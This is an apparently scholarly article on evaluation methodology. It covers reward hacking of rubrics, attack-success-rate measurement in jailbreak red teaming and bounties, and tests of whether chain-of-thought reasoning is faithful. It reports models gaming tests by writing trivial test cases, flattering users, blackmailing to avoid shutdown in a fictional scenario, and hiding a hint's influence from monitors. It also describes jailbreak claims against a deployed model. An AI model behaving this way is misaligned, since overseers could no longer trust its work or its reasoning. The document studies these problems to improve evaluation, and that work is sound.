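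Tian and colleagues limit this risk by replacing only items on which every answer gets full marks. An item that the model keeps failing stays in the rubric, so the standard can't drop to what the model already does, as it did for the two participants who gave up on proper nouns. In a second version of RARE, all prompts of one type share a rubric, and the language model may split items that are too difficult into simpler requirements. This version gained only 1.08 points over its fixed counterpart, less than the first version did, though other differences between the two versions of RARE could explain the smaller gain.

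A fixed rubric also makes a training run easier to follow. If the reward falls after someone changes the rubric's items, the model may have got worse or the rubric may have become harder. If the items and the judge stay fixed, a change in the average reward on the same prompts at least reflects a change in the answers.

Developers can make a rubric harder to exploit while keeping it fixed. *RubricArmor* repairs defects before training starts. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly omits some items at each step, so that the model doesn't keep training on exactly the same rubric. But omitting items can't make up for one that the rubric lacks. The list of fifteen conditions satisfies all five items in the patient rubric, so it will also get full marks on any subset of them.

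### Approval before the outcome, feedback after it

A designer also has to decide whether the judge should see what an answer leads to before rewarding it. Two results from 2025 seem to support opposite choices.

Farquhar and colleagues argue for rewarding each step before its outcome is known. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses an action to maximize

reward now + expected later rewards

and their method, MONA, replaces the later rewards with a forecast:

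reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is an estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task, and the overseer must make it without seeing the action's results.

In one experiment, a model first wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code, and its reward depended partly on whether the code passed those tests. The judge checked that the tests were correct, but not that they covered the problem well. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. It received a high reward but did badly on better, held-out tests. The model trained with MONA received less reward but did much better on the held-out tests. Because later rewards did not count towards the first step, it gained nothing by writing easy tests.

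A model trained this way won't learn a brilliant strategy that its overseer can't recognise as good, and Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025. The method also doesn't stop a model from fooling the judge with a single answer, such as flattery.

*RLHS* (2025) deals with that kind of answer. In standard training from human feedback, people rate advice as soon as they read it. A shopping assistant might tell a customer that a cheap television has every feature they want. The customer is pleased and gives a high rating, then gets home and finds a feature missing. *RLHS* shows raters a simulation of what would happen after the advice before they rate it. In three advice tasks and in experiments with people, this produced more useful advice than immediate ratings did, and users remained satisfied.

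Both results can be right because the models exploited different weaknesses. The programming model influenced the evidence that would later decide its reward, so waiting for the outcome gave it a reason to tamper with that evidence. The shopping assistant took advantage of what the customer didn't yet know, and waiting for the outcome would have exposed this.

The methods may be compatible. MONA rules out feedback from the actual results of the model's actions, but it allows the overseer to put much work into a forecast, and a simulated outcome is a kind of forecast. However, the simulation must not take the assistant's claims as given, or the assistant could learn to write advice that merely makes the simulated outcome look good.

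In both cases, the criterion is usefulness, and the designer does not change it after seeing the outcome. The methods differ only in what the judge knows when applying it.

### The training reward and the held-out measure

Developers who revise a reward need some other way to tell whether the model has improved. Mahmoud and colleagues used scores from a panel that played no part in training. In every run, the training reward peaked at or near the end, even when the panel's scores had peaked midway.

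A developer can repeatedly rewrite the reward after reading the model's answers and still make an honest claim about the finished model, as long as the claim rests on a held-out measure that stayed fixed. Rezaei et al. and Tian et al. both worked this way, adding new items to the reward but leaving the test criteria unchanged. A developer who rewrites the held-out measure after seeing the scores has the same problem as Gelman and Loken's researcher, whose data influenced the choice of test.

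The held-out measure should also differ from the reward in more than its questions. Rezaei and colleagues took some of their test rubrics from the same collections as the training rubrics, so a model that had learned to pad its answers to satisfy the training rubrics could also do well on the test rubrics. The length-corrected AlpacaEval score was a better check.

*Rubric Dropout* uses a second judge, stronger than the training judge and from a different model family, to score answers to unfamiliar kinds of prompts every 20 steps. The paper counts how often the training judge credits items that the stronger judge rejects. This can expose the training judge's mistakes, but it can't show what the rubric leaves out, because both judges apply the same items. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) plant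 known biases in a judge to see when a model starts to exploit them. This is useful for testing ways to detect hacking, although real judges may have biases that nobody has thought to plant.

The designer of the patient rubric could train one copy of the model with the over-listing penalty and one without. Doctors who haven't seen the rubric would choose between the two copies' answers to new questions. If the designer settles the questions, the doctors' instructions and the margin by which the penalised copy must win beforehand, they can't change them later to make the penalty pass. A designer who tries ten penalties and keeps the one doctors prefer would need new questions to test it.

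## Deciding what counts as a successful attack in red teaming

A designer who tries ten penalties and reports only the one that worked misleads readers, but a red teamer is supposed to keep trying until an attack works, so readers need to know how many attempts it took. They also need to know what counted as success, because a model under attack may answer half the question, answer a different one, or give advice that anyone could find in a library.

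### What an attack success rate counts

Red teamers usually take a list of n forbidden requests and allow up to K attempts at each. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write the usual attack success rate (ASR) as

ASR = (1/n) × Σ 1[J(qᵢ, yᵢₜ) = 1 for at least one t ≤ K], summing over the n requests

Here qᵢ is a request, yᵢₜ is the model's answer on attempt t, and J is the judge, which gives 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The term 1[…] equals 1 if any attempt at the request succeeds, so the rate is a share of requests, not of attempts.

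The number is meaningful only if the team fixes the list of requests, the definition of a harmful answer, the judge, the number of attempts, and the rule for combining the attempts' results. The formula above counts a request as a success if any attempt succeeds. *The Great Pretender* (2026) examines a much stricter rule, which requires every attempt to succeed.

If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

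1 − (1 − 0.01)^K

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of succeeding, and an attack counts as successful when at least one attempt works, the success rate is 1% for one attempt, about 10% for ten and 63% for a hundred. If every attempt had to work, the rate would fall to 0.01% with two attempts, even though the model behaves the same way in all these cases.

Two models can also have the same attack success rate on single attempts but very different rates on repeated ones. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer each time it receives any request, while another always gives a harmful answer to 1% of requests and never to the rest. Both score 1% with one attempt per request. With 100 attempts per request, the first scores 63% and the second still scores 1%. The team should choose K, the number of attempts per request, based on what the attacker can do. An attacker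 with unlimited attempts needs only one success, but if the developer bans accounts after a few blocked requests, the first few attempts matter most.

Nguyen and colleagues gave Llama 2-7B, an old open model, 50 forbidden requests without using any attack. It gave no harmful answers when they tried each request once. When they tried each one 100 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to half of the requests, according to a language model judge. With a cruder judge that counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as harmful, the figure was 100%.

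The number of attempts can also change which attack looks better. In one comparison by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that could generate up to 25 answers per request beat one that generated a single answer by 32 percentage points. When each could generate at most five answers, the second attack led by 50 points. The researchers had also changed how the first attack searched, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal.

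Researchers must also decide what counts as one attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, when three versions of the same attack were tested on one model, the best version succeeded on 69% of requests, while at least one of the three succeeded on 88%. Effort may also differ between attacks given the same number of attempts, since some use far more computing power per attempt. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes giving less credit to successes that took more steps.

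### When two rates can be compared

Suppose a new attack scores 65% on a model and an older one scores 40%. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when such a difference shows that the new attack is better. They compare the problem to a clinical trial. Doctors want to know how future patients will do, and the trial's survival rate is only an estimate of that. If researchers compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, the comparison would be worthless no matter how many patients they enrolled.

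In red teaming, the quantity to estimate is the true probability of success, α. To define α, a team needs to specify what counts as success, what range of requests it is considering, how it combines attempts and what conditions the attacker works under. Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates. Conceptual coherence means that comparing the two values of α makes sense, and measurement validity means that each measured rate is a sound estimate of its α. Precision alone isn't enough, because a team could define a harmful answer as one that contains the word "hibiscus" and measure that perfectly without measuring harm.

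Their main example of incoherence is a 2023 paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival on the same model. The researchers had picked the most promising of 392 answers to each request for their own attack, but had generated only one answer per request for the rival. If each attempt at a request has a 1% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 attempts will succeed. A fairer comparison would have given the rival 392 attempts too.

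The 2023 researchers had concluded that certain text-generation settings made models more vulnerable. Chouldechova and colleagues checked this by sampling 49 answers to each request under each of 49 settings. The success rate for single answers stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 answers rose steadily with randomness. Greater randomness made some requests less likely to succeed, but it also gave many that had almost never succeeded a small chance per attempt, which adds up over 49 attempts.

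They also tested how often requests succeed without any attack. They took 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 attack methods and sent each one to the model 50 times, unaltered. At least one answer was judged successful for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, and most had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Some of the 83% may also be false successes, since Nguyen and colleagues' result for repeated requests depended heavily on the judge. Even so, anyone who reports an attack's best result in 50 attempts should show that it beats sending the unaltered request 50 times.

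The 160 requests also had a validity problem, because many weren't harmful. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The earlier study had reported success rates above 80% for political requests on two OpenAI models, despite OpenAI's ban on political activities. But Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering only one of the ten political requests would clearly break OpenAI's policy. They considered seven borderline and two clearly allowed.

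Their theoretical argument concerns the judge's mistakes. On a single attempt per request, the expected rate is

E(ASR) = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR (true positive rate) is the share of real successes the judge recognises and FPR (false positive rate) is the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, α is 50% for two models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. With the first model, it recognises 76% of successes and wrongly counts 16% of failures, which gives a rate of 46%. With the second, the figures are 90% and 30%, which gives 60%. The second model looks much less safe only because the judge makes different mistakes on its answers.

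The more times a red team repeats an attack, the more likely a judge is to wrongly count at least one attempt as a success. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human verdicts. On a set of 400 answers, the best judge counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes. If these errors were independent, a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to fail on 45% of requests after ten attempts at each.

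Most of the models in these experiments are years old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current models, but the arithmetic applies to any model. Registering a comparison in advance doesn't make it fair, since a team could register a comparison of 392 attempts against one. Outsiders often can't correct the comparison afterwards, because they would need a detailed log of the answers. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments partly because the existing logs weren't enough.

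### Free attackers and a fixed winning condition

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test that comes closer to meeting both conditions. The company generated 10,000 attack prompts and tried them on a model with and without new classifiers. With the classifiers, the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. Because the prompts were the same, a gap that large is unlikely to come from the judge's mistakes alone.

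But a scripted test covers only the attacks in the script, and a developer can train its safeguards against those. Real attackers read each refusal and change their approach, and some invent methods that nobody had thought of when the testers wrote the script. Red teaming is useful because testers can do the same, which they couldn't if the plan fixed every attack in advance. The team can still define success in advance, because the definition concerns what the attacker gets from the model, not how they get it. The team can also fix how many people will search for attacks, for how long and with what access.

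Anthropic invited the public to attack its classifiers from 3 to 10 February 2025. Participants could use any technique to find a "universal" jailbreak, a single strategy that would draw detailed answers to all eight of Anthropic's questions. On the third day Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to get all eight answers and $20,000 to the first to do it with a universal jailbreak. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days, but four entrants had done so by the end, and Anthropic had to decide which of their jailbreaks were universal.

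| Definition of success | Entrants who met it |
|---|---|
| An accepted answer to the first question | 339 |
| Accepted answers to all eight questions | 4 |
| All eight with a universal jailbreak, counting a borderline case | 2 |
| All eight with a clearly universal jailbreak | 1 |

In the borderline case, the entrant had adapted the strategy for some questions and supplied parts of the answer to the last one. Anthropic ruled that the other two jailbreaks did not meet the definition in the contest guidelines, but it paid all four people who had passed all eight levels. Anthropic was judging attacks on its own product, but because it had set the condition in advance, it had much less freedom to change the result and could not deny that the four had passed.

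An automated judge decided whether each answer was detailed enough, but it refused to grade about 1% of submissions. Anthropic fixed these errors and regraded the submissions of two people who had reached the last question and failed it. Regrading them could only have added winners, so it is easier to trust than a correction that removes winners.

A fixed condition can still be too narrow. In an earlier private bounty, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on ten questions, and none found a universal jailbreak. The software developer Simon Willison objected that a jailbreak for only some of the questions would also have revealed a worrying gap. Whether partial success matters depends on the danger. Someone who needs every step of a process gains little from half of them, but a single answer may be enough to cause harm if it contains the hardest step.

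In its bounty for GPT-5, OpenAI offered $25,000 for one prompt that got the model to answer all ten biology and chemistry questions, and a smaller prize for partial success, which meant getting all ten answers with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) required one prompt that got the model to answer all five questions in a new chat without triggering moderation, and awards for partial wins were at the company's discretion. All findings were confidential, so outsiders could read the winning condition but could not check whether anyone had met it.

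### The dispute over Fable 5

No one had agreed on what would count as a successful attack when, in June 2026, people first claimed to have broken the safeguards on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The company had released the model on 9 June with classifiers meant to prevent its use in cyberattacks. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator soon announced a jailbreak and posted screenshots. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Anthropic replied that a true jailbreak would have to bypass its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. It also said that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. The security expert Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* that the restriction "was bypassed within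 days".

A second claim, by Amazon researchers, had greater consequences. They reported getting round the safeguards and making Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the finding a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" at most.

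The two sides could agree on what the model had done and still disagree about whether the attack succeeded. The Amazon researchers succeeded if success means getting past a safeguard, but probably not if it means giving an attacker something new. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models tested could write the same exploit code. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report at Anthropic's request and says she wasn't paid, told The Atlantic that this was "the model working as intended" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

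A developer has an incentive to narrow its definition of a successful attack after someone breaks its safeguards. On 30 June Anthropic described a category of "minor" jailbreaks, which unblock only requests that its classifiers refuse as a precaution, and put every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 in it. The company says it had warned at launch that some narrow jailbreaks were probably unavoidable, so the category wasn't entirely an afterthought. Outsiders can also test its claim about weaker models. Anthropic still treated the bypass as worth fixing, and trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

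Red teams are tempted to define a successful attack too broadly, because finding a jailbreak brings attention and sometimes money. They can count any answer that isn't a refusal, or information that anyone could look up. Pliny's claim of a successful attack was an example of this if Anthropic described the outputs accurately, but Anthropic was not a neutral judge.

Anthropic acknowledged that the industry had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity and that governments had no standard for when to act. It then published a draft severity scale from 0 to 4. Assessors score how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Under the draft, assessors could raise the resulting level but never lower it, which would make it harder to play down a serious jailbreak.

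The scale leaves more room for judgment on the first question. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools scores 0 overall, whatever its other scores, and by Anthropic's account the Amazon finding would probably score 0. Asking what an attacker gains is reasonable, but a developer could choose the comparison tools after seeing the jailbreak. The baseline also rises as other models improve. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that found a famous software flaw would have been serious in 2021, before anyone knew of the flaw, but would score 0 now. The developer and an outside assessor could prevent a dispute by agreeing on the comparison models before release.

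### Searching without a list

Published winning conditions direct participants' effort towards harms the developer has already thought of. Anthropic's eight questions concerned chemical weapons, so a participant who noticed the model encouraging a user's delusions would have won nothing for reporting it. Open-ended red teamers explore a model without a fixed criterion and report whatever alarms them. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt open-ended red teaming from their criticism because its purpose is to find "unknown unknowns" and show that they exist, not to measure how common they are.

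For that purpose, choosing the criterion late does little damage. Readers can examine a transcript and decide for themselves whether it is harmful. One transcript is also enough to show that a model can behave this way, as with anecdotes about scheming. The team still has to show that the transcript is genuine, which version of the model produced it, and that any dangerous instructions in it are correct.

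Counting such findings doesn't show which of two models is safer. If one team finds twelve problems in its model and another finds five in a different model, the first team may have worked longer, known more about the subject or counted smaller problems.

Finding no successful attack is even weaker evidence, because red teamers don't sample attacks at random. They follow hunches, and an approach that none of them tried might work every time. In a random sample of 300 independent attempts, a model that fails 1% of the time would show no failures only about 5% of the time, so a clean result would be good evidence that the true rate is lower. The 3,000 hours in Anthropic's first bounty are evidence that universal jailbreaks of that system were hard to find, but we can't use them to calculate the probability that one existed.

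After an open-ended finding, a red team can measure how often the attack succeeds by running a preregistered test on new requests. The transcript that prompted the test should not count toward the rate, because the team wrote its definition of success to fit that transcript.

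## Judging whether a model's written reasoning is faithful

Researchers who judge whether a model's chain of thought is faithful have to compare the text with whatever determined the model's answer, which they can't see. Red teamers can at least inspect the answer they are arguing about. Both the model and the researcher can rationalize. The model may write a justification for an answer it reached in another way, and the researcher may decide what counts as admitting the real reason after reading that justification.

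### The hint test

Researchers get around part of this problem by planting a cause themselves and checking whether the reasoning mentions it:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say C.
2. Ask the same question with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is B.
3. Keep the case only if the model's answer moves to B.
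4. Read the reasoning from the second run and decide whether it acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of the kept cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. If the hint changed the answer but the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning left out something that mattered. An acknowledgment is weaker evidence, because the reasoning may mention the hint and still misdescribe its influence.

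Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) credits *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) with introducing this kind of test. The 2023 paper found that a suggestion attributed to an expert, or a pattern in the position of the correct answers, could shift a model's answers without appearing in its reasoning. Much later work builds on *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), which used six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that argue for the same answer to two contradictory questions.

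Step 3 has a weakness, because a model may switch to B by chance. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, deal with this by running each prompt at least a thousand times. If the model gives the target answer with probability p₁ when the prompt contains the hint and p₀ when it doesn't, the hint must have influenced at least this share of the target answers:

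R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

If p₀ is 20% and p₁ is 50%, R is 60%. If the reasoning acknowledges the hint in only 15% of those answers, it must have left out the hint's influence in at least 45% of them, though nobody can tell which ones.

### Three judges and 10,276 cases

The result depends heavily on who or what does the reading in step 4. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared three ways of judging 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer of one of 12 open-weight models. A keyword search for phrases such as "the professor suggested" found that the hint was acknowledged in 74.4% of cases. The rate rose to 82.6% when a panel of three language models also reviewed the cases that the search had missed. Claude Sonnet 4, working alone, found acknowledgments in 69.7%.

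The gap between the panel and Sonnet varied greatly with the kind of hint.

| What the hint says | Keywords plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A professor favours this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
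| This answer comes from unauthorized access to the answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% |

The keyword search's overall rate is less certain than the other two because Young's breakdown by model agrees with 74.4%, but the breakdown by kind of hint implies about 82%.

Much of the disagreement is about whether the reasoning must show that the answer depended on the hint or only mention it. In one of Young's examples, the model writes that the professor suggested B, and that after carefully analysing the chemistry it also arrives at B. The keyword search counts this as an acknowledgment, but Sonnet doesn't, because the text presents the professor's view as incidental. Young instructed both Sonnet and the panel to look for dependence, but the panel reviewed only cases that the keyword search had not passed, so a bare mention was enough to pass.

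The choice of judge also changed which models ranked highest. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 with the panel, at 98.9%, but seventh with Sonnet, at 68.3%. OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth with the panel to third with Sonnet. The two rankings were related, with a correlation of 0.67, but someone choosing a model for its faithful reasoning could have picked a different one depending on the judge.

In *Lie to Me*, Young uses the same cases to compare the models and states that the study was not preregistered. The methods section describes Sonnet as a check on the panel, but the results section makes Sonnet the main judge. Young had predicted that models would be least likely to acknowledge hints about metadata and graders. With the panel as judge, metadata hints did have the lowest acknowledgment rate, and the professor hint had the highest. With Sonnet, the appeals to an earlier conversation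 and to a professor had the lowest rates, and Young concludes that social pressure is the hardest for models to acknowledge.

Young prefers Sonnet because Chen and colleagues had used a similar judge, which is a good reason. If Young switched to Sonnet late, the switch also made the prediction look worse. But Young still counts the prediction as partly supported because the earlier-conversation hint scored lowest "as predicted", although the prediction had put that hint in the group that should score higher. A registered rule for scoring the prediction would have prevented this.

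Researchers also have to choose which text to judge. A simpler keyword search found an acknowledgment in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers that a user would read. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

### What the agreement score means

Cohen's kappa measures how much more often two judges agree than they would by chance. Young's published figures for the professor hint show how to calculate it.

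| | Sonnet: acknowledged | Sonnet: not acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| Panel: acknowledged | 1,095 | 883 |
| Panel: not acknowledged | 2 | 54 |

The judges agreed on 1,095 + 54 of the 2,034 cases, or 56.5%. The panel found an acknowledgment in 97.2% of cases and Sonnet in 53.9%. If each had handed out its verdicts at random at those rates, they would have agreed in

0.972 × 0.539 + 0.028 × 0.461 ≈ 53.7%

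of cases. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

Kappa is only 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement, because Sonnet applies a much stricter standard than the panel. The two judges agree almost as often as their pass rates allow. Given how many cases each passed, they could have agreed on at most 1,153, which would have raised kappa only to 0.064. Sonnet also rejected 54 of the 56 cases that the panel rejected.

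Kappa is higher for metadata hints, at 0.36, but the disagreement is harder to resolve. The panel alone found an acknowledgment in 151 cases and Sonnet alone in 297, so making either judge stricter or more lenient would not reconcile them. In one of Young's examples, a model wrote that an answer fitted the "expected format". Sonnet counted this as a reference to the metadata, while the keyword search found nothing.

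### What fixing the judge in advance achieves

Suppose a company will rely on a model's reasoning only if the faithfulness rate is at least 80%. Qwen3.5-27B passes if the panel is the judge and fails if Sonnet is. If the company has registered one of these judges beforehand, it can't choose between them after seeing the scores. The registration would also have to specify the judge's exact instructions, which text it reads and how much of that text. Young's panel, for example, saw no more than 4,000 characters of each model's reasoning.

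This determines which number the company must report, but not whether that number measures faithfulness. A judge is reliable if its verdicts are consistent, and valid if they measure what they are meant to measure. A keyword search is reliable because it always gives the same verdict on the same text, but it isn't valid, because it will pass reasoning in which the model mentions the professor only to deny being influenced.

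Agreement with people is a better check, though it can also mislead. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, used a language model judge that matched their own labels 80% of the time. But when the judge reported that a text acknowledged the hint, it was right only 36% of the time, and it found only 31% of the texts that did. If all three figures describe the same sample, about 16% of the texts acknowledged the hint, so a judge that always answered "no" would have matched the human labels 84% of the time. Zaman and Srivastava disclosed the problem, repeated their main comparisons on texts that didn't contain the hint's words, and reached the same conclusions.

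Human labels can show whether a text mentions a hint, but people can't see what determined the answer any better than a language model can. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) warns that human judgments of faithfulness may be unsound for this reason. Researchers have built tasks in which the answer reveals the steps the model must have taken, so they can test judges against a known truth. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that such results are specific to those tasks.

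Young recommends using at least two judges and reporting a range, such as 69.7% to 82.6%. This stops a researcher from presenting one convenient number as a property of the model. But the range isn't a margin of error, because the judges partly measure different things, and the true rate could lie outside it. For DeepSeek-R1, Young's panel gave 94.8% and Sonnet gave 74.8%. Chen and colleagues reported 39%, far below both, although they used less explicit hints and possibly another version of the model. A researcher can also widen or narrow a range by choosing which judges to include.

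A company with an 80% rule can't act on a range of 68% to 99%. It needs one main definition, which it can choose by asking what the result is for. If people will read the reasoning to learn why a model recommended a treatment, the company should require the text to say what the answer depended on, since a text that mentions the professor and then claims an independent analysis would mislead them. If a monitor only needs an alert that something outside the question may have influenced the answer, a mention is enough. The company could register that definition for its decision and name in advance the other judges whose results it will also publish. This would be a small version of reporting every reasonable analysis.

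Industry proposals differ on how much to standardize. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) calls for standard evaluations, with results published alongside each model. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) specifies what developers should disclose but lets them use the best method available at the time. This flexibility makes sense while nobody has a valid judge to standardize on, but it also lets each developer pick a judge that makes its model look good.

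### Changing the reasoning and watching the answer

Causal tests rely less on a reader's judgment of the reasoning. Anthropic's *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes inserting mistakes into a model's reasoning, or paraphrasing it, and checking whether the answer changes. Models relied heavily on their written reasoning in some tasks and mostly ignored it in others.

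Zaman and Srivastava applied a test of this kind to reasoning that had failed the hint test. They replaced the whole text with three dots and counted the reasoning as faithful if the answer changed. In many settings, more than 20% of the texts that had failed the hint test passed this one, and in one setting 60% did. They argue that a short text can't list every influence on an answer, so reasoning that omits a hint may be incomplete but not false.

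The warning about the word "unfaithful" is fair, but one test measures whether the written reasoning affects the answer, and the other measures whether it discloses what influenced the answer. A model could write a biased chemical argument for B because a professor favoured B. Deleting the argument might change the answer, which would show that the reasoning mattered, but a reader of the argument still wouldn't know about the professor's influence.

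Zaman and Srivastava also sampled the reasoning repeatedly. When one small model was given the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts acknowledged it was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that much of the apparent unfaithfulness is incompleteness. But a model that acknowledges the hint only 13% of the time would have an 89% chance (1 − 0.87¹⁶) of doing so at least once in 16 independent attempts. Extra attempts inflate this rate just as they inflate an attack success rate, and a monitor normally has only one text to read.

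Their better evidence comes from swapping texts between the two runs. Let p be the probability of the hinted answer:

direct effect = p(hint, original reasoning) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

indirect effect = p(no hint, reasoning written with the hint) − p(no hint, original reasoning)

If the reasoning were only a justification added afterwards, the indirect effect should be zero. With the professor hint, it was above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning never acknowledged the professor. With the metadata hint, which gives the answer away, the direct effect was usually larger, and this fits rationalization better.

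Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, traced how a hint's influence builds up. They took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a professor's hint, but which never mentioned the hint. They then gave the same model longer and longer portions of that reasoning without the hint. Across 40 questions, the hinted answer usually became more likely gradually, with no single decisive sentence. The hint also made the model less likely to reconsider, since the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often. They call this nudged reasoning. Such reasoning may contain no lies, so a judge looking only for lies could miss the hint's influence.

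Reasoning can also state a motive that made little difference. Macar and colleagues studied a fictional scenario in which models blackmail someone, apparently to avoid being shut down. The reasoning sometimes included sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". The researchers removed these sentences and had the model continue from that point, repeating this until the idea no longer came back. This hardly changed how often the model chose blackmail, while removing sentences that planned the blackmail had a larger effect. They conclude that the statements about survival work more like rationalizations than causes. Alternatively, something like self-preservation may influence the model without passing through those sentences, in which case deleting them wouldn't remove it. Either way, the sentence is weak evidence of the model's motive, and a hint test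 would not have revealed the problem.

Causal tests also require researchers to make choices. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences discouraging blackmail, the model's behaviour barely changed. Sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated at the same point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. A researcher who tried only the handwritten sentences might have concluded that the reasoning didn't matter.

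Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, added a more forceful line to a model's reasoning, telling it to leave Einstein out of a list of great scientists. The model usually did, but when asked why Einstein was missing, most models seldom gave the real reason. For these answers, the written reasoning was a much better guide to the cause than the later explanation.

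### Reasoning that is useful without being faithful

A safety team may not need a complete account of how a model reached its answer. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning if the model is doing something dangerous.

METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) tests this idea with mathematics problems that the models couldn't solve without a clue. The problems required a written number because models can guess multiple-choice answers. Under a strict definition of faithfulness, the reasoning had to acknowledge the clue, and models often failed to do this. A relaxed definition also accepted reasoning that showed every major step in working out the clue. In one of METR's invented examples, the clue is 7 + 8 × 2, and the model writes that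 it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then adds 7. This reasoning fails the strict test because it misstates where the sum came from, but it passes the relaxed one. Among 21,272 runs with clues too complex to use without written reasoning, METR found only three that plausibly failed the relaxed definition.

METR also built a detector that read the problem, the reasoning and the answer but not the clue. It caught 99.3% of the runs in which a model had used a clue, and nearly as many when the clue was so simple that the model needed no written reasoning to understand it. It wrongly flagged 3.8% of the runs without a clue, compared with 0.05% in the runs METR had used to develop it. The final test's more varied prompts may explain part of the increase, but METR would have badly underestimated the false alarm rate if it had reported only the development runs.

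Even a 3.8% false-positive rate is high if the behaviour is rare. If 100 out of 100,000 runs involved sabotage, a detector with these error rates would catch 99 of them and raise about 3,800 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 39 would be real. METR had also prompted its models to rely on the clues, because they often ignored them otherwise.

METR's argument is most convincing for behaviour that takes several steps to work out, such as planning sabotage. But Bürger and colleagues found that written reasoning can fail to show what influenced an answer even when the model needs the reasoning to reach it. They gave a small model difficult thyroid cases that it almost never diagnosed correctly without written reasoning. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of its correct diagnoses, and a note querying whether the patient took a thyroid hormone influenced at least 24%, but the reasoning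 almost never presented either as a factor.

Their judge distinguished facts the model used from facts it merely repeated, and it matched the researchers' own labels about 95% of the time, so a bad judge is unlikely to explain the result. However, a model could get a perfect score on their measure by calling every fact influential. They tested only harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters.

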